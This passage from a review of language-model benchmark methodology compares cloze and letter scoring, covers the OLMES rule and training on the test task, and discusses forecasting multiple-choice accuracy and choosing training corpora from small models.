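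*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the original hypothesis. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both had access to the same facts. With 1 billion parameters, the English model led by 5.3 points on ARC Easy under raw scoring, 71.6 to 66.3. When the models had to write their answers, both scored about 33 per cent. PMI scoring narrowed the lead only to 4.4 points and lowered the English model's accuracy by 10 points, almost exactly as much as it had lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy on the same benchmark in 2021.

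Janeiro and colleagues then addressed the missing wordings with a method called ParaEval. It has another language model write up to five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and scores each option by its most probable wording. In a comparison averaged over three training runs, the English lead on ARC Easy shrank from 2.3 points to 0.3. The distractors need paraphrases too, because scoring an option by the best of several wordings can only help it. Replacing only the right answer with its best-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points, and replacing only the distractors lowered it by about 12.

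ParaEval scores each answer by its best wording rather than the sum of all its wordings, because Janeiro and colleagues want to know whether a model knows a fact in any form. An answer whose probability is spread thinly over many phrasings therefore still scores too low. The score also depends on what counts as a paraphrase. ParaEval would correct the low score for "whirlpool bath" if the paraphrasing model offered "bathtub", but a stricter model might leave "bathtub" out because it is a different thing.

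Covering more wordings of each answer can also change which model scores higher. Janeiro and colleagues trained a third model on English text that they had translated into Spanish and back, which changed the phrasing but kept most of the content. On HellaSwag, this model scored 40.1 under raw scoring, behind the 44.5 of the model trained on the original English. Under ParaEval it scored 42.7 and the original-English model scored 41.5.

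## The same benchmark scored by answer text and by letter

Switching from cloze scoring to letter scoring often changes a benchmark score more than any correction for length or wording, and it can raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on another. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models both ways on eight benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, average accuracy was 41.5 per cent with cloze scoring and 77.8 per cent by letter. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, it was 70.8 per cent with cloze and 34.4 per cent by letter. Both benchmarks offer four options, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. The scoring method therefore determines whether these models appear much better at school science or at continuing a passage.

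The 22 models come from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families and have 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent, first without solved examples in the prompt and then with ten. The ten-example figures are means of the models' individual results. In PIQA, a model chooses the better of two ways to reach a practical goal, and in WinoGrande, it chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence.

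| Benchmark | Letter, no examples | Cloze, no examples | Letter, ten examples | Cloze, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 80.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | 79.4 | 54.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | 66.5 | 48.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | 78.5 | 48.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
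| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 68.2 |

### What solved examples change

Without examples, average scores are higher with letter scoring on the first five benchmarks and with cloze scoring on the last three. Adding ten examples doesn't change which method scores higher on average on any benchmark, but it nearly closes the gap on CommonsenseQA and PIQA and shrinks it from 36 points to 8 on HellaSwag.

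The HellaSwag average of 34.4 combines widely different scores. Half of the 22 models scored between 25 and 27 per cent by letter, about what guessing would give, while the instruction-trained Mistral Small reached 86.3 per cent, above its cloze score of 80.7. A single solved example was enough to change the result for some of the others. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 29.2 to 84.5 per cent by letter, above its one-example cloze score of 76.4. It could evidently already do the task by letter, but the prompt without an example consisted only of the word "Context:", the passage, four lettered endings and the word "Completion:", and contained no instruction to reply with a letter. With ten examples, 8 of the 22 models scored higher by letter than by cloze on HellaSwag, and 12 did so on PIQA.

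The cloze prompts put models at a similar disadvantage on the question-answering benchmarks. Lee and colleagues gave the model only the question, without "Answer:" after it, and scored each option as the next words. Adding one solved example raised Qwen3-8B-Base's cloze score on CommonsenseQA from 31 to 71 per cent. Much of the 30-point gap on that benchmark therefore arose because the prompt didn't indicate what kind of text should follow the question.

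For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model, adding examples to the prompt reversed the comparison the other way, in favour of cloze scoring. Without examples, the model scored 52 per cent on CommonsenseQA by letter and 39 per cent with cloze scoring. With ten examples, it scored 29 per cent by letter and 61 per cent with cloze scoring. A claim that a benchmark gives higher scores in one format therefore needs to specify the models and the prompt.

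### Questions that depend on the other options

Some questions make little sense without their options. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as one answer. That answer is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Cloze scoring doesn't show the model the list of options, so the model is answering a different and partly meaningless question. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the ARC questions by whether an option could be judged without seeing the others, and it classified 31 per cent of ARC-Challenge and 21 per cent of ARC-Easy as needing the other options.

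These shares are one model's judgement. Such questions could explain much of the gap, but not all of it. Even if models got every one wrong with cloze scoring and right by letter, that would account for 31 of the 36 points on ARC-Challenge. If they guessed under cloze scoring and got 90 per cent right by letter, it would account for about 20. The rest must come from questions that a model could in principle answer without seeing the list.

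### Tasks that resemble ordinary text

Lee and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande favour cloze scoring because models learn by predicting how text continues, and the task in these benchmarks is to continue a text. Gu and colleagues observed the same tendency for HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In their cloze version of WinoGrande, the model scores the same continuation for both options, for example "is small" after "The garage" and after "The backyard", so the length or rarity of an answer cannot distort the comparison.

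The explanation fits the averages better than it fits individual questions. Lee and colleagues based a rule on it that assigns cloze scoring to a question only if an option fits into the question's text to form a coherent statement. They labelled 200 training questions from each benchmark by this rule, trained a small text classifier on the labels, and used it to choose the format of each test question. This should have raised accuracy if resemblance to ordinary text were what mattered, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA, 8 on MMLU and 6 on PIQA, compared with using each benchmark's better format throughout.

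The models did far better on OpenBookQA when scored by letter than by answer text, even though many of its items look ideal for scoring by text (cloze scoring). These items are the beginnings of sentences, such as "When standing miles away from Mount Rushmore", and the options complete them.

Cloze scoring's advantage on HellaSwag also shrinks as models improve. Gu and colleagues wondered whether letter scores would eventually overtake cloze scores, and in their extended results letter scores were higher for four of 40 models, including Qwen2.5-72B at 97.5 per cent. The cloze format's resemblance to training text probably helps models less as they get better at handling lettered lists.

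### Matching an answer to its letter

Researchers call a model's ability to match an answer to its label "symbol binding." Robinson and Wingate argued in 2023 that this ability determines how well a model does on questions with lettered options.

There is good evidence that scoring by letter understates the ability of weak models. Of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge, eight scored between 24 and 28 per cent by letter but between 31 and 50 per cent by answer text (cloze scoring). These eight could pick out some correct answers by their text but couldn't express them as letters. Gu and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. On MMLU, its cloze score was informative early on, while its letter score stayed at guessing level until about 400 billion tokens. The letter score then rose past the cloze score, which levelled off.

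A comparison with the previous version of the same model separates the skill from the knowledge:

| MMLU accuracy, per cent | Letter | Cloze | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 54.4 |

The developers announced that the new version improved on MMLU by 24 points. The table shows a 26-point improvement when answers are scored by letter and a 2-point improvement with cloze scoring, which uses the answer text. Most of the announced improvement probably came from the model getting better at answering lettered questions.

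Lee and colleagues point out that binding alone cannot explain the HellaSwag results, because models that bind letters well on one benchmark still score badly by letter on another. Given five examples, Llama3-8B scored 79 per cent by letter and 57 per cent with cloze scoring on ARC-Challenge, but 64 per cent by letter and 82 per cent with cloze scoring on HellaSwag. Perhaps binding is harder when the options are whole sentences with similar content, but none of these studies tested that directly.

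For the puppy question, leaving out the list of answers changes what is being asked. In the other cases, the letter version tests an additional skill. The reversals therefore don't show that a model lacks a stable ordering of the answers. Rescaling can't explain them either, because it leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Choosing a format for each question

After their hand-written rule failed, Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on the models' results. A model answered each training question in both formats. If it was right in only one format, and gave the right answer a higher probability there, they labeled the question with that format. If it was right in both, they chose the format with the clearly larger gap between the model's top two options. They dropped questions with no clear winner.

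The trained selector beat the better single format by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. On the other five benchmarks in its training data, it changed accuracy by about a point or less. Lee and colleagues infer that even continuation tasks contain many questions better suited to scoring by letter, and that evaluations using one format underestimate models.

There is a problem with this inference. The paper lists the inputs to the selector as the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If that index is the position of the right answer, the selector can raise accuracy without learning anything about formats. Suppose a model that misunderstands lettered prompts always replies A. It is right whenever the answer happens to be A. A selector that knows the right position can use letter scoring on exactly those questions and cloze scoring on the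 others. With letter accuracy a and cloze accuracy c, the combined accuracy would be about

a + (1 − a) × c

The reported gains are very close to this formula for models whose letter scores are at guessing level:

| Model and benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Formula | Selector's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PIQA | 49.1 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
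| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 51.6 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

A match this close means that the selector found nearly every question on which the model's letter was right by luck. The wording of a question shouldn't reveal when a guess will be lucky. The most striking case is Qwen3-0.6B on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. The model scored about 50 per cent by letter and 53 per cent with cloze scoring, both close to chance, yet choosing between the two methods question by question produced 81 per cent.

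The selector could also do this without the index if it had learned to answer the questions itself, since its training data included thousands of questions from each of these benchmarks. Either way, the extra accuracy would come from the selector. On SocialIQA, a benchmark about social situations that Lee and colleagues kept out of the selector's training, the average gain was 0.07 points. Their comparison of the two formats doesn't depend on the selector.

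### Why ARC-Challenge looked hard

Borchmann argues that ARC-Challenge is considered hard for modern language models largely because of cloze scoring. When he let Llama 3.1 70B see all the options, its accuracy rose from 64 to 93 per cent. The accuracy gap between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge also shrank, by a factor of up to six in the models he compared. In Lee and colleagues' averages, the gap shrank less, from 21 points under cloze scoring to 11 by letter.

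Developers had meanwhile changed their method without drawing attention to it. Technical reports rarely describe the scoring, so Borchmann re-ran the benchmark both ways and checked which result matched the published one. For two generations of Meta's Llama models he found:

| Model | Published score | Re-measured, cloze | Re-measured, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
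| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 |

The published scores improve by 35.5 points from one generation to the next, but when both generations are scored by the same method, the improvement is only 7 or 12 points, depending on the method. Matching scores is indirect evidence of which method was used, but the two methods give such different scores that a mistake is unlikely in this case. Gu and colleagues give a similar example for Llama3-8B, which scores 78.6 in Meta's documentation and 60.2 on a public leaderboard, both labeled "25-shot ARC-Challenge". The first is a letter score and the second is a cloze score.

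Borchmann found the same effect on other benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48 to 89 per cent on OpenBookQA, and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 96 per cent, above the human score of 92. On SocialIQA, scores rose by up to 24 points, which left the best models about 5 points below humans. Researchers had earlier cited a gap of about 30 points on that benchmark as evidence that language models lack social common sense. That comparison was unfair because the human participants had seen all the options and the models had not.

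He would keep cloze scoring for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the task is to continue or complete a text, and sees no reason to drop it on plain yes-or-no questions. For PIQA, he would show the answer options. The 22-model averages give little support to that choice, since cloze scoring was 18 points better on PIQA without examples and the two formats were level when ten examples were given.

### The OLMES rule

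OLMES, an evaluation standard proposed by Gu and colleagues, scores every model on every benchmark both by answer text (cloze) and by letter, and reports the higher score. It does this because a weak model may be unable to use letters, which makes its letter score almost uninformative about its knowledge, while cloze scoring understates what a strong model can do. On ARC-Challenge, Llama3-70B gets 31 per cent of questions wrong with cloze scoring and 6 per cent wrong by letter.

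The standard fixes the other evaluation choices in advance. Every prompt for a given benchmark contains the same five hand-picked examples, with the right answers spread over the available letters. For ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA and MMLU, the standard divides cloze scores by the number of characters in the answer. This correction was the best or nearly the best on those benchmarks, and existing software already supports it. The standard uses PMI on only three benchmarks, partly because it requires an extra computation for every answer.

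BoolQ and WinoGrande get no correction. BoolQ's only answers are "yes" and "no", and dividing by characters would favour "yes" because it has one more letter. This correction raised several models' scores on BoolQ, but Gu and colleagues rejected it as an accident of spelling. Putting the reason for a correction ahead of its effect on the score is a good principle. Fixing the correction for each benchmark lowered scores only slightly. On every benchmark, the prescribed correction scored, on average, no more than 1.1 points below the best one for each model.

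### When newer models look better than older ones

The format can decide whether a whole generation of models seems to have improved. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, because from about then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the training text. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

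A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training and r is the accuracy of guessing. Below the threshold c, the equation predicts guessing, and above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that θ, the advantage of newer models over older ones, was small and not statistically significant on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag with cloze scoring, which uses the answer text. When they rewrote the same questions in MMLU's lettered style, θ became large and significant, about the same size as on MMLU itself, where newer models led by 7 points. When they scored MMLU by cloze, the newer models' advantage disappeared.

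These results suggest that newer models had not simply memorised the test questions, because memorised answers to ARC or HellaSwag should have helped under cloze scoring too. The better explanation is that newer models had more practice at lettered questions, which the paper calls training on the test task. The paper describes this training as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but also as a reason not to compare the scores directly.

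### Giving every model the same practice

Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. For multiple choice, they trained each model for three passes over about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. After that, newer models had no significant advantage on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag, even when scored by letter. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which rose from chance accuracy to well above it.

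Extra training might hide a real difference between models as well as remove an unfair one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the cause of the gap. They trained one copy of each older model on the practice questions and left the other copy alone, which recreated a gap like the one between the generations. When they then trained both groups on the practice questions, the gap disappeared again.

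The test shows that the method can remove an advantage due to practice, but not that it would preserve an advantage due to knowledge. The cloze results help because they involve no extra training and also show no lead for the newer models. Cloze scores level off in strong models and may miss real progress, but the result after equal practice was a letter score, which does not level off in the same way. The two results agree despite their different weaknesses, so the conclusion that newer models of that period did not know much more for the same amount of computation is fairly secure. It does not extend to the models of 2025 and 2026, which the study could not include.

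Giving all the models equal practice took about 10,000 hours of training on high-end processors, compared with about 400 hours to test them. Equal practice also requires suitable questions, which may not exist for a specialised subject.

### What happens to apparent emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and it appears abruptly in larger ones, so that small models' results don't predict it. Performance on MMLU was a standard example. Among the older models in the 56-model study, accuracy scored by letter stayed near chance up to about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly the amount used to train the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then rose.

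After models were trained on 64,000 lettered practice questions, their accuracy began to rise above guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the level of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. This was about a seventeenth of the computation needed before the practice. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then explained 95 per cent of the variation between models, up from 63 per cent.

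Another explanation of emergence is that accuracy is too coarse a metric to show gradual gains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, which does register gradual gains because it measures the squared error of the probabilities, but the abrupt rise on MMLU remained. When they switched to cloze scoring, the curve was smooth even with accuracy as the metric. The abrupt rise came mostly from a sudden gain in the ability to answer by letter, as in the training of OLMo-7B-0424.

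### How far rankings move

Equal practice changed the ranking of individual models as well as the comparison between generations. The 56 models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. The largest moves were 16 places on MMLU and 21 on GSM8K. Before equal practice, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 for their computation, and all the Pythia models scored about as well as guessing on MMLU. Afterwards, the three families followed nearly the same curve.

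Smaller changes can also reorder a leaderboard. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani and colleagues changed details of MMLU, such as the order of the choices or the method of selecting an answer, and saw models move by up to eight places. But naming the subject in the instructions hardly affects the ranking, according to Gu and colleagues, who cite the same paper.

The best method can even differ between question types within a single test. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared five ways of getting an answer from four models: free writing, scoring the answer text, scoring labels, asking the model to rate each answer, and measuring the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the answer. The questions covered seven aspects of language use, including irony, humour, deceit and metaphor. For one GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, free writing, scoring the answer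 text and scoring labels each came first on some aspects but not on others.

Averaged over the seven aspects, labels worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free writing worked best, and answer text also beat labels. Each aspect had only 20 to 40 items, so a single item shifts the score by 2.5 to 5 percentage points, and some of the changes in ranking may be noise. The study is stronger evidence that no method is best everywhere than that any particular ranking is correct. Researchers who try several methods and report one can get quite different results depending on which they choose, even if they don't intend to mislead.

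### Whether the better of two scores is fair

The OLMES rule limits that freedom even though it always selects the higher score, because it is fixed in advance and applies to every model alike, so nobody can use it to favour a particular model. There is also reason to trust the higher score more, since a model can score at guessing level just because it fails to handle the format. A score 50 points above guessing on a thousand questions is very unlikely to be luck, though it could arise if the options themselves give the answers away.

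Taking the higher of two scores inflates results slightly through chance. If both formats had the same true accuracy and independent errors with standard error σ, the higher score would exceed the truth by σ/√π, or 0.56σ, on average. OpenBookQA has 500 questions and a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the inflation would be a little over one point. It should be smaller in practice, because both formats use the same questions and their errors tend to coincide. An evaluator could remove the inflation by choosing the format on a separate set of questions. It is very small compared with differences of 20 or 30 points between formats.

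A more serious difficulty is that the rule may compare a cloze score with a letter score. Falcon-7B and the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B come out nearly level on ARC-Challenge under OLMES:

| Model | Letter | Cloze | OLMES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 50.6 |

Falcon leads slightly when both models answer without seeing the options (the cloze format), and StableLM2 leads by 23 points when both answer by letter. Neither comparison shows the near-tie. Reporting the higher score also means that, once a model's letter score overtakes its cloze score, a developer can raise the reported result by training the model on lettered questions. Under OLMES, OLMo-7B-0424 scores 14 points higher on MMLU than its predecessor, although its cloze score rose by only 2.

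Whether the rule is fair therefore depends on the claim. The better score is a more informative estimate of what one model can do than a score from a format the model can't handle. It is also the prudent choice in tests for hazardous knowledge, where a low score is reassuring. For a claim that one model knows more than another, or that one training corpus is better than another, both models need the same format or the same practice. Evaluators using OLMES have already computed both scores, so they can report both without extra work. Doing so would have exposed the Falcon and OLMo cases at once.

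Scoring each question by whichever format gave the right answer is never fair, because it gives the model two attempts. A model that guessed at random, independently in each format, would score 44 per cent on four-option questions (1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44) and 75 per cent on two-option questions.

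## Forecasting ability and choosing training data from small models

Training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so developers first train small ones to predict how the large one will perform. This works very well for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training computation increases, and developers can extend the curve to much larger models. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the difficulty with multiple-choice benchmarks to the incorrect answer options.

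### Where the link with computation weakens

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on 12 benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA, WinoGrande and MMLU. The models within a family differ in size, amount of training text, or both, and the largest model overall has 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the computation used to train each model as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each question, they then calculated the rank correlation between C and the scores of the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that more computation always went with a higher score, and 0 means there was no such tendency.

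An evaluator gets from the log-likelihood of the right answer to accuracy in three steps, where M is the option mass:

log P(right | x) → P(right | x) → P(right | x) / M → 1 if the right answer ranks first, otherwise 0

On ARC-Challenge, the correlations weakened along the way:

| Score for the right answer | Depends on the distractors? | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | no | about 90% |
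| Raw answer probability | no | about 90% |
| Renormalised probability | yes | about 40% |
| Accuracy | yes | fewer still |

Turning a log-likelihood into a probability leaves the models in the same order, so the rank correlations cannot change. Correlation with computation drops most when the evaluator divides that probability by the total probability of the answer options, because the score then also depends on the wrong options. The Brier score, a squared-error metric, correlated with computation about as well as the renormalised probability did, so using a smoother metric did not restore the correlation. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Across benchmarks, model families and four ways of summarising the correlations, the scores' correlations with computation were in the expected order at least 82 per cent of the time with one type of correlation and 90 per cent with another.

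Part of the last drop occurs because accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so it can't follow computation closely. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, accuracy never falls as the models get larger, but its rank correlation with computation is just 0.58. The renormalised probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so this limitation doesn't explain the drop from 90 to 40 per cent.

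### A right answer that gains probability and loses its share

Suppose four models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" by choosing from Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart. Each model was trained with ten times as much computation as the one before. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Computation | Canberra | Sydney | Perth and Hobart together | Log-likelihood of Canberra | Renormalised probability of Canberra | Top answer |
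|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.006 | −4.6 | 0.50 | Canberra |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.008 | −3.9 | 0.45 | Canberra |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.010 | −3.2 | 0.35 | Sydney |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.010 | −2.5 | 0.73 | Canberra |

Canberra's raw probability doubles from each model to the next, so a forecaster who had seen only the first three models could predict the fourth exactly. Its renormalised probability falls over those three models because Sydney gains probability faster than Canberra does. It then jumps to 0.73 in the largest model, which has learned to distinguish the capital from the biggest city, whereas a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further fall.

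The same kind of reversal occurred between models X and Y in the first section. Between the first model and the third, the probability of "Canberra" grew fourfold and that of the distractors 7.4-fold, so Canberra's share fell. Forecasting that share requires forecasting both probabilities. Someone who forecasts only the right answer's probability, even accurately, may be wrong about whether its share will rise or fall.

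The falling share follows from arithmetic, but it also reflects a real error, because the third model would get the question wrong. A developer who tracked only the raw probability of Canberra would miss this error.

Accuracy is harder still to predict, because it depends on the strongest single distractor. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a right answer with probability 0.4 on a four-option question. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, the model is right, but if it all falls on one distractor, the model is wrong. They argue that such swings do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability between distractors affects accuracy only if one of them is close in probability to the right answer.

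They found that right and wrong answers usually gain probability together as computation grows, which suggests that wrong answers follow trends of their own. But among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer on each question, but leave open whether this would work. Their study analyzed finished models and made no forecasts.

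### Forecasts of accuracy since 2024

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did make forecasts, and their main method ignores the distractors. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the cloze accuracy of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models took about 1 per cent of the large ones' computation. The method first predicts the loss on the right answer, which is its negative log-likelihood divided by its length in bytes:

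L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here D is again the number of training tokens. An S-shaped curve then converts the loss into accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The curve is flat at guessing level for weak models and flattens again near 100 per cent for strong ones. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the curve's constants separately for each benchmark. The forecasts were off by about 4 percentage points on average. They were within about 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA, but were off by 10 or 11 points on ARC-Challenge.

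The good forecasts suggest that distractors interfere less with predicting benchmark averages than with predicting results on single questions. On those four benchmarks, the probabilities of the right answer and the distractors must have changed together closely enough for one curve to fit models of very different sizes. However, all the models shared an architecture and a mixture of training text, so the curve might not hold for a model trained on different text.

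Bhagia and colleagues also reintroduced the distractors by replacing L with the negative logarithm of the renormalised probability. The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Forecast from the right answer's loss | Forecast from the renormalised probability |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 13.1 |
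| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| SocialIQA | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Each method does better on four benchmarks, but the results on MMLU and HellaSwag are the most trustworthy because these benchmarks have by far the most questions. When Bhagia and colleagues used the large models' actual values instead of predicted ones, the renormalised probability gave the better estimate of accuracy on average, as expected, because accuracy depends on the distractors. But the renormalised probability barely changes as accuracy improves. On PIQA, which has two options, it rises from 0.50 at guessing to only 0.52 at 83 per cent accuracy (0.69 to 0.65 as a negative log), so a tiny error in forecasting it becomes a large error in predicted accuracy. The length correction probably explains the narrow range, as it did for "iron" in the Earth's-core example.

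Forecasting letter scores takes much more computation. The small models score near chance when answering by letter, so Bhagia and colleagues had to use early versions of the large models. They predicted the final MMLU letter scores to within half a point, but only after a quarter to a half of the large models' training was complete.

Later studies disagree about how well such methods work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that benchmark performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula predicts accuracy directly from computation, without predicting loss first. Bhagia and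 colleagues had found their own one-stage formula less reliable than their two-stage method.

Other researchers do not use a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to forecast from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for S-shaped curves. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) do not use the answer options. They run the model on a worked solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and record statistics such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most probable. From the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model, they forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps with an average error of 2.4 points. Forecasts based on the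 amount of computation or on loss on web text missed by more than 5 points. On HellaSwag, their error was 0.3 points, against 9 or more for the other forecasts, but on OpenBookQA they missed by 7 points, while the forecast based on computation was almost exact.

### Two opposite rankings of six Norwegian corpora

The evaluation method can also change which training corpus comes out ahead, even though identifying the best corpus should be easier than forecasting a score. Qian and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, studied 26 two-billion-parameter models, each trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. The models differ only in their training corpora. The researchers tested them on 80 tasks, some multiple-choice and some requiring written answers.

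Six of the models learned from Norwegian text. Four of their corpora came from the web, and the other two were machine translations from English. Qian and colleagues ranked the six on multiple-choice tasks under two plausible set-ups, both with five solved examples in the prompt:

| Choice | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring |
| Metric | Accuracy | Raw answer probability |
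| Length correction | None | Per character |
| Common scale for the tasks | Guessing is 0, a perfect score is 1 | Standard deviations from the task's mean |
| Averaging | Over categories of task | Over tasks |

MADLAD-400, a web corpus, ranked first under set-up A and last under set-up B, while the two translated corpora moved from the bottom to the top. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones, was −0.6. This means that 12 of the 15 possible pairs among the six corpora were ranked in the opposite order. A developer would therefore choose to collect Norwegian web pages after using set-up A, but to translate English ones after using set-up B.

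Renormalisation cannot explain this reversal, since neither set-up uses the renormalised probability. Only set-up A compares the right answer with the distractors, but any of the other four differences between the set-ups could matter as much.

One possible cause is option mass, M. A model that picks among four letters at random gives the right one a probability of about M/4, so set-up B would rank such models by how readily they answer with a letter. The scaling in set-up B would give even small differences of this kind full weight. Finding the actual cause would require changing one design choice at a time and checking whether the ranking of the corpora changes.

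### Measuring the quality of a test signal

Qian and colleagues did change one choice at a time, but they wanted to find out which choices give a developer the clearest signal during training. They used three measures of quality.

- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the amount of training so far and the model's score, averaged over the models. It is high if scores keep rising.
- Non-randomness is the gap between the best final score and the score of a guessing model, divided by the noise. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's last five scores, averaged over the models.
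- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings at successive points in the later part of training. It is high if the order of the models stays the same.

They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better. The table gives these win rates in per cent, averaged over the three measures, for the models with 2 billion parameters and three larger ones with 7 to 9 billion.

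| Option | 2-billion models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answer probability | 93 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Cloze scoring | 76 | 61 |
| Letter scoring | 20 | 38 |

By this standard, set-up A used the better form of question but the worse metric, and set-up B did the reverse. The two set-ups produced opposite rankings, and each had one serious weakness for models of this size.

The advantage of raw answer probability is convincing for small models, where it won more than 90 per cent of comparisons on every measure, but doubtful for larger ones. For the larger models, it won only 44 per cent of comparisons on monotonicity and 52 per cent on ranking consistency, so its overall win rate of 63 per cent implies a rate of about 93 per cent on non-randomness. But a raw probability counts as far from random much more easily than an accuracy score does, because Qian and colleagues set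 its guessing level at zero, whereas the guessing level for accuracy on a four-option question is 25 per cent. The ranking consistency result also rests on few comparisons, because there were only three larger models. Qian and colleagues describe the differences between small and larger models as suggestive.

They compared renormalised probability with the other metrics only in Norwegian. They report the results as an average rating between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they ranked all the set-ups in a language on each quality measure, then averaged the ranks of the set-ups that used a given metric.

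| Metric | 2-billion models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answer probability | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Renormalised probability (Norwegian only) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.38 | 0.46 |

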